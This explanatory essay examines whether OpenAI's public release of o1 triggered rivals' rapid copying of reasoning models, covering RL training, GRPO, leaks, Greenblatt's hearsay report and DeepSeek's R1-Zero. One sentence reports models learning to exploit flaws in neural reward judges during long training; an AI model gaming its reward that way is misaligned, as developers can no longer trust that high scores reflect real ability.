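# Public release as the trigger for copying AI advances, and what happens when advances stay internal

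## What is claimed about o1's release?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, without publishing the method. Within about four months, other laboratories had comparable models, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The episode has become a common example in arguments about how long an AI company can stay ahead of its rivals.

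One explanation for the speed is that the release made the copying possible, because it proved that the approach worked and let outsiders observe the model's behavior. If so, a lab that kept such an advance internal might hold its lead for much longer than four months. But if rivals would have made the same advance anyway, secrecy would do little to extend the lead.

### What o1 was

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that progress from 2020 to 2023 came mainly from enlarging that stage. Users had already noticed that a pretrained model does better on hard questions when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer*, Jesse Hoogland's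 attempt as an outsider to work out what OpenAI had done, lists several limits of prompting, including that the user has little control over how much work the model does and that long outputs tend to fall into loops or fabrication.

OpenAI trained the model to produce useful chains instead of merely asking for them. It used reinforcement learning, in which outputs receive a score and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI did not disclose how it scored them. The version that other laboratories later described openly is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works as follows. The developer takes a pretrained model and a stock of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many attempted solutions to each problem. The checker gives 1 to an attempt with a correct final answer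 and 0 to the rest. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the chains that ended well become more probable. If *x* is a problem, *y* the whole text the model writes, *r(x, y)* the checker's verdict and π_θ the model with parameters θ, training tries to raise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with *y* drawn from π_θ( · | x),

which is just the average share of attempts that come out right. Suppose the model solves some problem in 2 attempts out of 16. Training favours the sort of steps found in those 2, and on a later round it may solve the problem in 4. Nobody has to write a model solution or mark the working.

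Habits such as checking an answer or abandoning a bad approach can emerge from this procedure without anyone programming them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, describes this happening in DeepSeek's training. But if a model's individual steps are too unreliable, its long chains never reach a correct answer and there is nothing to reinforce. So the method became practical only once pretrained models were good enough, and by 2024 several companies had such models.

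o1 made large gains on problems whose answers can be checked. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 12% on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, and o1 scored 74%.

### Why fast matching became an argument against secrecy

Three months before the release, a prominent forecast pointed the other way. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, argued that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances and that outsiders should expect "far more divergence" between laboratories, between countries, and between proprietary and open models. (*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes the passage in order to dispute it.)

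o1 looked like a test of that forecast. OpenAI kept the method to itself and even hid the raw chain of thought from users, naming competitive advantage among its reasons. Then R1 arrived. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* stated the puzzle plainly: OpenAI's techniques had emerged from years of work by elite researchers, and an upstart had caught up in months. Amodei, writing about a week after R1 appeared, judged that it essentially replicated o1, at similar scale and with similar results. The tempting conclusion was that secret methods give no lasting lead.

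Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls this pattern the "four minute mile" effect in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too, and they put a lot of effort into reimplementing it. The name refers to the popular story that after Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, other runners soon did the same because they now knew it was possible.

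That mechanism depends on rivals knowing that something has been achieved, not how it was done. OpenAI hid the method behind o1 but advertised the results and sold access to the model. The episode is therefore much weaker evidence about companies that also conceal the model than about companies that conceal only how it works.

### Greenblatt's report

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given the clearest statement of the view that the release mattered a great deal. In a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, he wrote that a source he considered credible had told him OpenAI kept the improvements behind o1 internal for a while before releasing the model. According to this account, OpenAI employees believed other leading companies had already figured out similar things, but those companies were substantially behind, and the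 release helped them far more than OpenAI had expected. Greenblatt thought there had been one more such misjudgement, at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The claim comes secondhand from one unnamed source. The post includes no dates, documents or names of the rivals said to be behind. Someone inside OpenAI could know directly how long the work had gone unreleased and what colleagues believed about competitors. But the claim that competitors were behind is about other companies, and nobody outside the conversation knows what the source based it on. A commenter also asked whether "employees" meant the leadership, which matters because a false impression among researchers might not have influenced the decision to release.

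Another rumour is hard to reconcile with this one. In a footnote to Epoch AI's essay, the author reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Both rumours could be true if Anthropic was well behind on 12 September and only needed to know what to aim for, in which case the release was extremely informative. Alternatively, Anthropic may already have had most of the pieces, and Greenblatt's source was wrong about at least one company. Both accounts are hearsay, so they are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

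Another commenter asked Greenblatt what rivals could have learned from the release, since OpenAI had not explained its method and rumours of the project were already circulating. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written on release day, introduces the models as the ones previously rumoured under the codename "strawberry". Greenblatt replied that outsiders learned a few useful facts, largely by using the model and less from the announcement. Greenblatt added that other companies had not been very motivated to copy the work before the release, because they did not know how important it was or how good the results were.

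Convincing scores alone could motivate other developers to copy an advance, but learning from the model's behaviour requires access to it. If motivation were the main cause of copying, announcing a result while withholding the model would still lead others to try to reproduce it.

Greenblatt also concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well until o1's release, despite press reports, a point the usual account of o1 leaves out. He suggested that companies may believe they are in a close race when they are not, which would make it harder for them to coordinate.

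### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that o1's release caused the copying has a weak version, that the release sped copying up, and a strong version, that there would have been no rapid copying without it. Both compare what happened with a world in which OpenAI used o1 internally and gave no sign of it.

In the weak version of the claim, a laboratory that never releases an advance gains an unspecified amount of extra time, which might be six weeks or a year. Meanwhile, rivals can hire its staff, pick up gossip, or discover the same method independently. In the strong version, the lead lasts roughly as long as the concealment. The laboratory's competitors would then be badly out of date, and so would outsiders who judged the field by the models on sale.

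Taken at face value, Greenblatt's report supports the weak version, with a large effect. It does not establish the strong version, because it contains no estimate of how long the other laboratories would have taken on their own. The four-month figure cannot provide that estimate, since rapid matching would occur if the release had triggered the work or if several laboratories had already been about to finish.

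Amodei explains the speed by how little companies were spending on reinforcement learning in early 2025. The stage was so new, he wrote, that spending was still very low and going from $0.1 million to $1 million bought huge gains, so anyone with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He called this a "crossover point" that would pass as companies spent more. He does not mention the release's influence. His argument explains why followers needed so little money and time once they had started, but not why they started when they did, so it is compatible with the weak version. It does count against treating four months as a general constant, because an advance that costs a great deal to reproduce would take longer to match however openly the leader displayed it.

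### The four parts of a copying lag

Copying lag is the time a follower takes to match a leader, and its length depends on when the count starts. The lag behind o1 was about four months from its release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so the lag from when OpenAI first had the advance would be about four months plus the time OpenAI held it back. An advance that stays internal has no release date, so its lag can only be counted from when the leader first had it.

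The lag breaks into four parts, which can shrink or grow separately.

1. *Learning that the advance exists.* A rumour may start this stage, but a rumour about a competitor's project is cheap and often wrong. It ends when the follower has good reason to believe that the thing works.
2. *Deciding to pursue it.* A follower has to take researchers and computing power away from something else. Greenblatt's point about motivation belongs here: a company can have heard of an advance and still not think it worth the cost.
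3. *Finding the method.* After o1 came out, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* described it as a system of coordinated operations, very complex to run, more than as a single model. Hoogland set out four families of explanation, from simply training on the attempts that a checker had approved to elaborate tree searches like those of game-playing programs, and argued that there were only so many ways to combine the ingredients. A short list of candidates helps, but someone still has to run the experiments that eliminate the wrong ones.
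4. *Building the system.* This covers the data, the engineering and the training run. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new run, during which the leader moves further ahead. For R1 the extra work was probably small, because DeepSeek already had a strong pretrained model.

If A, D, M and B are the lengths of these parts, the lag counted from the leader's advance is at most A + D + M + B. It can be shorter because a laboratory may collect data and write training code while still looking for the method. Independent discovery skips the first part, since the follower doesn't need to hear of the leader, and it is the only route when nothing leaks.

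### Degrees of disclosure

A follower's options depend on exactly what the leader reveals, so the categories "released" and "secret" are too coarse. These disclosures can be ranked roughly by how much they help the follower.

| Degree | What a follower has | What it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No sign of the advance | Nothing |
| Rumour | Unconfirmed reports, a codename, gossip | Learning that the advance exists, unreliably |
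| Announced result | Scores or solved problems, with or without an outline of the approach | Learning that it exists, and deciding to pursue it |
| Restricted access | Chosen partners use the model | The same, plus some of the search for the method if partners pass on what they see |
| Public access | Anyone can use the model within the developer's limits | Finding the method, and building if the follower trains on the outputs |
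| Published method | A description of the training | Finding the method |
| Published weights | The trained parameters themselves | Building, since the follower can run and modify the model |

The order is only approximate, because a company can publish a paper about a model that nobody else may use, or release weights while saying little about how it produced them. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Even a published method leaves work for those trying to reproduce a model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, found that the best design of the learning algorithm and the rewards was still underexplored.

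A company can also publish results for one model while releasing a weaker one. The headline scores OpenAI published in September 2024 were mostly those of o1, but rivals and the public could use only o1-preview, an earlier version that solved 45% of the AIME problems. A participant in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought laboratories would probably make such a gap deliberate policy, using their best models internally and releasing significantly less capable ones.

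The release of o1 does not help distinguish Greenblatt's two mechanisms. OpenAI took o1 from rumour to public access in one day, so we cannot tell from the followers' timing whether the scores or hands-on use prompted them.

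## What could rivals learn before the release, and what did the release add?

By 12 September 2024, most of the ingredients of a reasoning model had been published, and the press had twice reported that OpenAI was working on something similar. Outsiders lacked evidence that combining those ingredients at scale would give results like o1's.

### Methods in print

The oldest relevant recipe is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes a rationale for each answer. The developer discards the rationales that led to a wrong answer, trains the model on the rest and repeats the process with the improved model. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), the progress report of a Shanghai-led group that tried to reproduce o1, lists STaR among the early work on models that refine their own reasoning. Anyone who had read the STaR paper knew that problems with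 known answers could be used in place of human-written solutions, but the paper did not show how far the gains would go with much more training.

In May 2023 OpenAI researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, whose first author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1. The paper concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its outcome. According to Interconnects, step scores are appealing because a model that gets a single verdict on a long solution has a hard time learning where it went wrong. Lightman and colleagues found that step scores were better than whole-solution verdicts at picking good solutions out of a batch. Their result left open whether step scores would also help train the model that writes the solutions. But rivals could learn from the paper what OpenAI had been thinking about, and it came with a public dataset of graded steps, PRM800K.

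DeepSeek came closest to the eventual recipe. In February 2024 Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. The standard algorithm of the time, PPO, trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops it. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. If the attempts earn rewards r₁, …, r_G, attempt *i* gets the weight

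Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

and training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model. Take 16 attempts, of which 2 are right, and score them 1 and 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. When 14 of the 16 are right, the numbers swap round: a success earns only +0.4. A rare success therefore changes the model far more than a routine one.

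So a workable, inexpensive learning algorithm was public seven months before o1, but the experiments with it were much less encouraging. Shao and colleagues trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 attempts at each, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. They capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which left little room for trying an approach and abandoning it. After training, the majority answer among several attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. They concluded that the training had made the model more dependable on problems already within its reach, and had probably not enlarged its basic abilities.

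A rival reading this in the spring of 2024 would have had reason to see reinforcement learning as a final refinement. The rival would also have had reason to look in another direction. In DeepSeek's tests on a still smaller model, rewarding individual steps worked better than rewarding outcomes, and the suggestions for future work included better step-by-step scorers and tree search, where the model explores several continuations at each step.

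### Q* and Strawberry

The first leak came out of the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 22 November 2023, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, that several staff researchers had sent the board a letter about a powerful discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The reporters cited two people familiar with the matter. The next day, Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, gave the project's name as Q*. According to the leak that Interconnects quotes, a new model with vast computing resources could solve certain mathematical problems. Altman himself had hinted at an advance the day before his dismissal, when he told an audience that he had recently been in the room while the company pushed back the frontier of discovery, according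 to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

None of this described a method, so outsiders tried to work one out from the name. A popular guess combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with A*, a classic search algorithm. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also thought Q* was some kind of search over a tree of reasoning steps. The leak may well have harmed rivals somewhat by drawing attention to search.

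News of Strawberry emerged in July 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) was better sourced than the Q* story, because the reporters had seen an internal OpenAI document and spoken to a person familiar with the project. According to the longer extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Working On New Reasoning Technology Under Code Name 'Strawberry'*, the document set out a plan to use Strawberry for research, and Reuters could not establish how close it was to public release. Siegler, commenting on the story in *'Strawberry' Fields of Research*, found in it "seemingly a lot and frustratingly little". Axios pointed out that eight months after the Q* rumours, OpenAI's newest product was GPT-4o, which lacked that reasoning ability.

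Shortly before the launch, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that researchers hoped to put Strawberry into a chatbot as soon as that autumn. They cited two people who had been involved in the effort.

By early September, rivals who followed the news closely knew that OpenAI had a reasoning project, that it had begun with mathematics, that it used a lot of computing power and that a product was near. They had no scores to compare with those of their own models and no description of the training. Even if they believed all the reports, they would have struggled to decide how many people to move onto a competing project.

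### The view from inside OpenAI

The path to o1 was not obvious to its builders either. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital after the release, Brown recalled a general conviction that something in this direction would work, "but the actual path to get here was never clear". The research took years and much of it failed, but OpenAI's leadership kept funding it through the early setbacks.

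Lightman was less convinced at the start. He had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at maths, and he and his colleagues had built several specialised systems for it. Then, after various fixes, a model they trained with the method that became o1 beat all of those systems. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it stop, write that something was wrong and go back. He had not expected that from a model that only predicts the next token.

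Brown also said that the team had held long discussions about how to get a model to notice its mistakes and change course. They eventually decided to at least try letting it think for longer as a baseline, and the behaviours appeared almost by themselves.

These are recollections by employees of a company with a product to promote, and people tend to tidy up the story of a success. But the detail about the baseline is awkward enough to be believable, since it amounts to admitting that they tried the simple method late. It also shows what would have been most useful for a competitor to know, which is that a simple method, given enough training and enough room to write, would overtake specialised systems. Competitors had read the same papers and would probably have started with specialised systems, as OpenAI did, so they could learn this only by running the experiment or hearing about the result.

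Rivals who learned this still had work to do. Lightman said that researchers from universities are often surprised by how much of the work is engineering. Brown compared o1's prospects with the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took years even though the idea behind it sounded simple.

### What OpenAI put on show

OpenAI said in the announcement that o1's performance consistently improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Two scatter plots, one for training and one for answering, showed its accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with computing power on a logarithmic scale.

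These plots probably mattered more to rival laboratories than the headline scores did. DeepSeek's experiments had suggested that reinforcement learning made a model steadier and then stopped helping. The plots showed that, at least for OpenAI, the gains continued. A team whose first small run gave a gain of a few points now had a reason to spend ten times as much on the next one. Brown had wondered before the launch whether anyone would appreciate this and was surprised by how many people did.

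The benchmark table showed where the method worked. Besides the AIME result, o1 answered 77% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, against 51% for GPT-4o, and its rating on the programming contest site Codeforces was 1,673, against 808. Human graders preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in maths, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. The large gains were on problems with checkable answers, which was a clue to how the model was trained.

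Some of the other numbers could mislead outsiders. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 93% by sampling 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. A similar scorer helped choose which programs a specially trained version of o1 submitted at the 2024 informatics olympiad. Outsiders who already suspected that o1 depended on learned scorers could take these results as confirmation, although OpenAI had described using the scorers only to choose among finished answers.

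OpenAI also published eight complete chains of thought. Qin and colleagues counted the tokens and most frequent words in them, and had two mathematics doctoral students go through the reasoning on maths problems.

| Sample problem | Tokens in the chain | Some frequent words |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 18,751 | Therefore (48), But (42), Wait (14) |
| Cipher | 8,915 | Alternatively (21), Wait (13) |
| Crossword | 5,311 | Across (37), So (33), Possible (13) |
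| Coding | 3,259 | then (4), Let me (2) |
| Science | 2,411 | But (5), Alternatively (2) |
| Health science | 1,010 | So (5), But (3) |
| English | 757 | because (8), why (7) |
| Safety | 510 | So (6), But (3) |

Harder problems had longer chains, and the chains for the hardest problems changed direction often. Five of the eight chains exceeded the length cap that DeepSeek had used in February, and the maths chain was about eighteen times as long as the cap, though the two groups may have counted tokens slightly differently. The examples therefore suggested letting the model write for much longer, a concrete lesson that had not appeared in any press report. However, eight examples picked by the company's own staff are a small sample, and one reader of Jesse Hoogland's primer on o1 warned against relying on single sentences in marketing material.

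People with access could learn a little more. Willison went through the developer documentation on release day and reported that a request could take from a few seconds to several minutes. Developers paid for "reasoning tokens" they couldn't read, and OpenAI advised setting aside about 25,000 of them for a suitable problem. The output limit was 32,768 tokens for o1-preview and 65,536 for the smaller o1-mini, compared with 16,384 for GPT-4o. At the price Interconnects reports, $60 per million output tokens, a 25,000-token chain cost $1.50. Interconnects also gives an easy question on which o1 used 225 tokens where an ordinary model would need 10 to 12. By submitting different kinds of problems and checking the billed token counts, users could learn how many reasoning tokens o1 used on each.

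### What stayed hidden

Four things that a follower would have wanted were missing.

- *The reward.* Outsiders could not tell whether scores attached to steps or to outcomes.
- *The data.* OpenAI (2024), in the December edition of the o1 system card, a document on the model's safety testing, mentions public web data, material licensed from partners and datasets built in-house. Its account of the training does not give the number or the type of the problems on which o1 practised.
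- *The size of the model.* Lambert guessed that it was no larger than GPT-4o and perhaps smaller, because it had to write so many tokens.
- *The raw reasoning on ordinary queries.* Users of ChatGPT saw a summary that a model had written, and developers saw nothing. According to Interconnects, OpenAI sent cease-and-desist emails to people who tried to extract the chains. Asked in the Sequoia interview whether hiding them had been contentious, Brown said he did not think so, and compared it to withholding a model's weights.

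Brown's comparison suggests that OpenAI thought a large supply of raw chains of thought would be nearly as useful to a rival as the model itself. The obvious use for them is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

### Hoogland's elimination argument

Hoogland thought that the gaps mattered less than they seemed to. OpenAI had said little, he wrote, but had let slip enough "to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". Its one sentence on training mentioned reinforcement learning, chain of thought and data efficiency. He concluded that o1 was an ordinary pretrained language model that OpenAI had trained further, and that the novelty lay in the data and the training process, so nobody needed to look for a new architecture. He also ruled out the idea that the gains from longer thinking came from taking a majority vote over many short answers, because voting soon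 stops helping.

His four families of explanation lay inside that boundary. They follow a public talk by the researchers Rush and Ritter, and each uses a verifier, meaning anything that estimates whether an answer is right.

*Guess and check* is STaR's approach with the verifier as the filter. With *process rewards*, the verifier also scores partial solutions, and reinforcement learning uses those scores. *Guided search* uses the verifier while a solution is being written. The system generates several possible next steps, follows the promising ones, and trains the model on what the search found, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned from its own search. In the last candidate, which could be called *stitched corrections*, the developer joins a failed attempt to a successful one with a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" and trains the model on the result.

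| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | The simplest option, with a long published record | Probably wasteful of computing power; "reinforcement learning" would be a generous name for it |
| Process rewards | *Let's Verify Step by Step* had shown the value of step scores | No public example of a model writing and grading within one chain |
| Guided search | Would account for the backtracking in the samples | Complex, expensive, and with little success in open research |
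| Stitched corrections | Would account for "wait" and "alternatively" | Brown had stated that the team did not build these behaviours in |

Only the last row contains a direct public statement against a candidate. Brown said in a talk that the team had been working out how to enable such behaviours when it found the model "figuring [it] out on its own". If he was right, this rules out any method that writes the corrections into the training data. OpenAI staff also said that o1 was a single model, which is evidence against a search running while the user waited, although guided search could still have been used in training. The objections to the other candidates come from Hoogland's judgment of what was practical, and a well-read outsider could have made the same judgment without o1.

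The fragments therefore gave rivals a good idea of the general approach but little of the recipe. Rush thought the most likely answer was something involving process rewards. The recipe DeepSeek published for R1 scores final answers, not the steps, so it is closest to guess and check, with a proper learning algorithm in place of the filter. The pattern of the benchmark gains was a better clue. Hoogland had expected a learned verifier, but a reader who replied argued from that pattern that OpenAI had probably automated most of the checking by using problems with known answers. That reader could also draw on Lambert's later experiments along these lines.

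Hoogland also had some hindsight. He published before R1 came out in January 2025, but DeepSeek and the Chinese company Alibaba had already shown reasoning models, which he cites as a sign that the open community might have caught up. His argument is therefore weaker evidence of what a rival could have deduced in the first weeks.

Ruling out one candidate also saves little work. If a team considers the four candidates equally likely and tries them one at a time, it needs 2.5 trials on average to reach the right one. With one wrong candidate ruled out, it needs 2. Most of the work is within each trial, in choices such as the learning algorithm and how to batch the attempts. Hoogland set these choices aside while granting that they were the difficult part, and OpenAI had said nothing about them.

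### Where outsiders looked first

Within days of the release, Lambert concluded from the same fragments that o1 probably wrote several candidates for each reasoning step, graded them and continued from the best, with one model acting as both writer and grader. One reason was the price, which was high for a model he believed was no bigger than GPT-4o, and he asked where the computing power was going. Another was the logarithmic axis on the thinking-time plot, which he thought did not look like the cost of simply writing more tokens. The samples also wandered and recovered in a way he had not seen in ordinary language models. When an OpenAI representative said that o1 was a model and "not a system", he suspected that the statement was incomplete.

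The price was the weakest of these clues, since it also reflects what customers will pay. Brown's account of a model that learned to backtrack during training explained the samples more simply. OpenAI did not publish its method, so Lambert may have been right about some parts of o1, but the followers did not need the components he described. He expected o1 to be harder to copy openly than ChatGPT had been. He thought an open copy would need expert annotators to write the first reasoning paths, good process reward models and hundreds of thousands of expensive samples, and that only a few organisations could afford it. A research manager who believed this in September 2024 might have hesitated to try.

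Qin and colleagues, mostly at the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, show what one team did with the clues. Their first report covers the period from the day of the release to 8 October. They wanted to document their attempt as it happened, including the mistakes, so that others would waste less effort. They did not aim to equal o1.

After studying the eight samples, the researchers tried four ways to produce long reasoning chains with the same features. The first was a tree search with a reward for each step. In the second, a model chose at each point whether to continue, reflect, go back or stop, and a critic commented. In the third, two models debated, one reasoning and the other criticising. In the fourth, people wrote down their full thinking, including dead ends.

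The tree search became the core of the work. A model proposes 3 possible next steps, then 3 more from each of those, and so on to a depth of 10, where the last layer alone would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps. To limit the computation, a scorer keeps only the best few steps at each layer. If it keeps 3, each layer after the first has only 9 new steps. The researchers first used Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, as the scorer. It did poorly on hard problems, so they replaced it with o1-mini, which was better at spotting bad steps. On one test, o1-mini scored 0.855 and Math-Shepherd 0.734 on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses.

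That substitution is an easily overlooked benefit of public access. Within a month of the release, a university group was using one of OpenAI's reasoning models as a judge in its effort to reproduce o1. If OpenAI had announced o1 without releasing a model, the group would have had the samples and plots but could not have used the model this way.

From each tree, Qin and colleagues took a path that included some wrong branches, with the scorer's reasons for rejecting them, and ended at a correct answer. Training directly on these drafts worked poorly, so they had GPT-4o rewrite them into smoother prose, which produced 327 long chains. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these chains scored 47.0% on 500 MATH problems, against 38.6% for the same model trained on short, direct solutions from the same trees. They called this "journey learning" and believed they had decoded the most crucial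 component of o1. Journey learning is a form of stitched corrections, the candidate that Brown's remark counts against.

The gain of 8.4 points is evidence that models learn something from reasoning chains with mistakes that they don't learn from clean solutions, but it is poor evidence about o1. DeepSeek had started from the same base model in February and reached 51.7% on MATH with GRPO and no search tree. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ and DeepSeek trained on far more questions, but it doesn't suggest that the tree was worth using.

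After their work on long chains, Qin and colleagues added a round of training that came closer to the recipe that later worked. They sampled 20 answers to each question, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and trained the model to prefer the right ones. The score rose from 47.0% to 47.2%, and in a second version of the model from 42.8% to 44.0%. They called the improvement modest and listed reinforcement learning as future work. A single round on a small model was far too little to show the effect in OpenAI's training plot, which the group had already seen. In *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), published that November, they turned to distillation instead.

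## How quickly did others match o1, and how did they do it?

Unlike the Shanghai group, the companies that matched o1 already had large models of their own. About ten weeks after o1-preview came out, they released their first rivals to it, and after about four months they released models comparable with the full o1.

### The order of releases

On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and published higher scores for the full o1, which it released in December, so competitors had two targets to match.

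The table gives scores on AIME 2024, the 30-problem olympiad qualifier mentioned earlier. Most of the scores come from a comparison in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose project is described below. Moonshot AI's k0-math and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are included only for their dates. By late 2026 the leading laboratories all sold models that reason at length and researchers had moved on to far harder tests, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

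| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sept 2024 | 0 | 44.6% | Preview |
| k0-math | Moonshot AI | 16 Nov 2024 | 65 | – | Preview |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 Nov 2024 | 69 | 52.5% | Preview |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 Nov 2024 | 77 | 50.0% | Preview |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 Dec 2024 | 84 | 74.4% | Full model |
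| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 Dec 2024 | 98 | 60.0% | Preview |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | 79.8% | Full match |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | 77.5% | Full match |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 165 | – | Full model |

Small differences in the score column mean little, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, from December, which scored 79.2%, and the gap of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. Testing conditions also varied. Muennighoff and colleagues pasted the 30 questions into Gemini's web page by hand because they got errors when using its programming interface.

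DeepSeek's preview was the first model with a good claim to have matched o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that it reached o1-preview's level on two maths tests and promised to publish the model later. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter report, it beat o1-preview on AIME and on MATH (91.6% against 85.5%) and was slightly ahead on Codeforces. It did worse on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. DeepSeek also published its own version of OpenAI's plot of accuracy against thinking time. The preview solved 21% of AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% when it used the most.

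The news surprised people who followed the field. One wrote in a forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, that they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

But the November models had matched only o1-preview, the weaker of the two o1 models OpenAI was already selling. The smaller o1-mini, public since September, did much better on AIME. DeepSeek and Moonshot report a score of 63.6% for it, and Muennighoff and colleagues report 70.0%. On either figure, no rival in the table passed it before 20 January.

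R1 came 130 days after OpenAI published o1's scores, but only 46 days after OpenAI released the model that earned them.

Release dates also depend on when a company chose to publish, which may be long after it had a working system. Anthropic comes last in the table, but according to the rumour that Epoch AI passed on, it reimplemented reasoning models within two weeks. If the rumour is right, Anthropic took about five months to turn its copy into a product, and the table greatly overstates its lag.

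### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test how far reinforcement learning could go by itself, and R1 as the product. *DeepSeek-R1*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, describes the training in enough detail to follow step by step.

DeepSeek started with its pretrained model V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its training data was 14.8 trillion tokens and included a great deal of maths and code. The researchers think this is why the model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on worked examples before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it hypothesized that human-written examples might keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

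The model received a short instruction to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each training step covered 32 questions. A program then scored every attempt on two things:

- *Accuracy.* For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known result. For code, a compiler ran the submission against test cases.
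- *Format.* The reasoning had to sit inside its tags.

The two scores counted equally. GRPO, which DeepSeek had published that February, used them to weight each attempt by comparing it with the other 15. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges here because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges' flaws during long training, and because retraining the judges takes computing power.

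R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easy ones was close to its maximum early on.

The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the course of training, although no part of the reward was for length. DeepSeek counted words that signal second thoughts, such as "however", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end as at the start. "Wait" was rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. It was also frequent in OpenAI's sample chains of thought.

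The researchers also had to let the model write longer attempts. They set the cap at 32,768 tokens, 32 times the cap in the February experiments, and doubled it at step 8,200. Accuracy and the length of the attempts both jumped at that point. The two caps equal the output limits that OpenAI had listed for o1-preview and o1-mini, but this may be a coincidence, since both numbers are powers of two, which engineers choose by habit.

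### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese, and its reinforcement learning had used only problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages.

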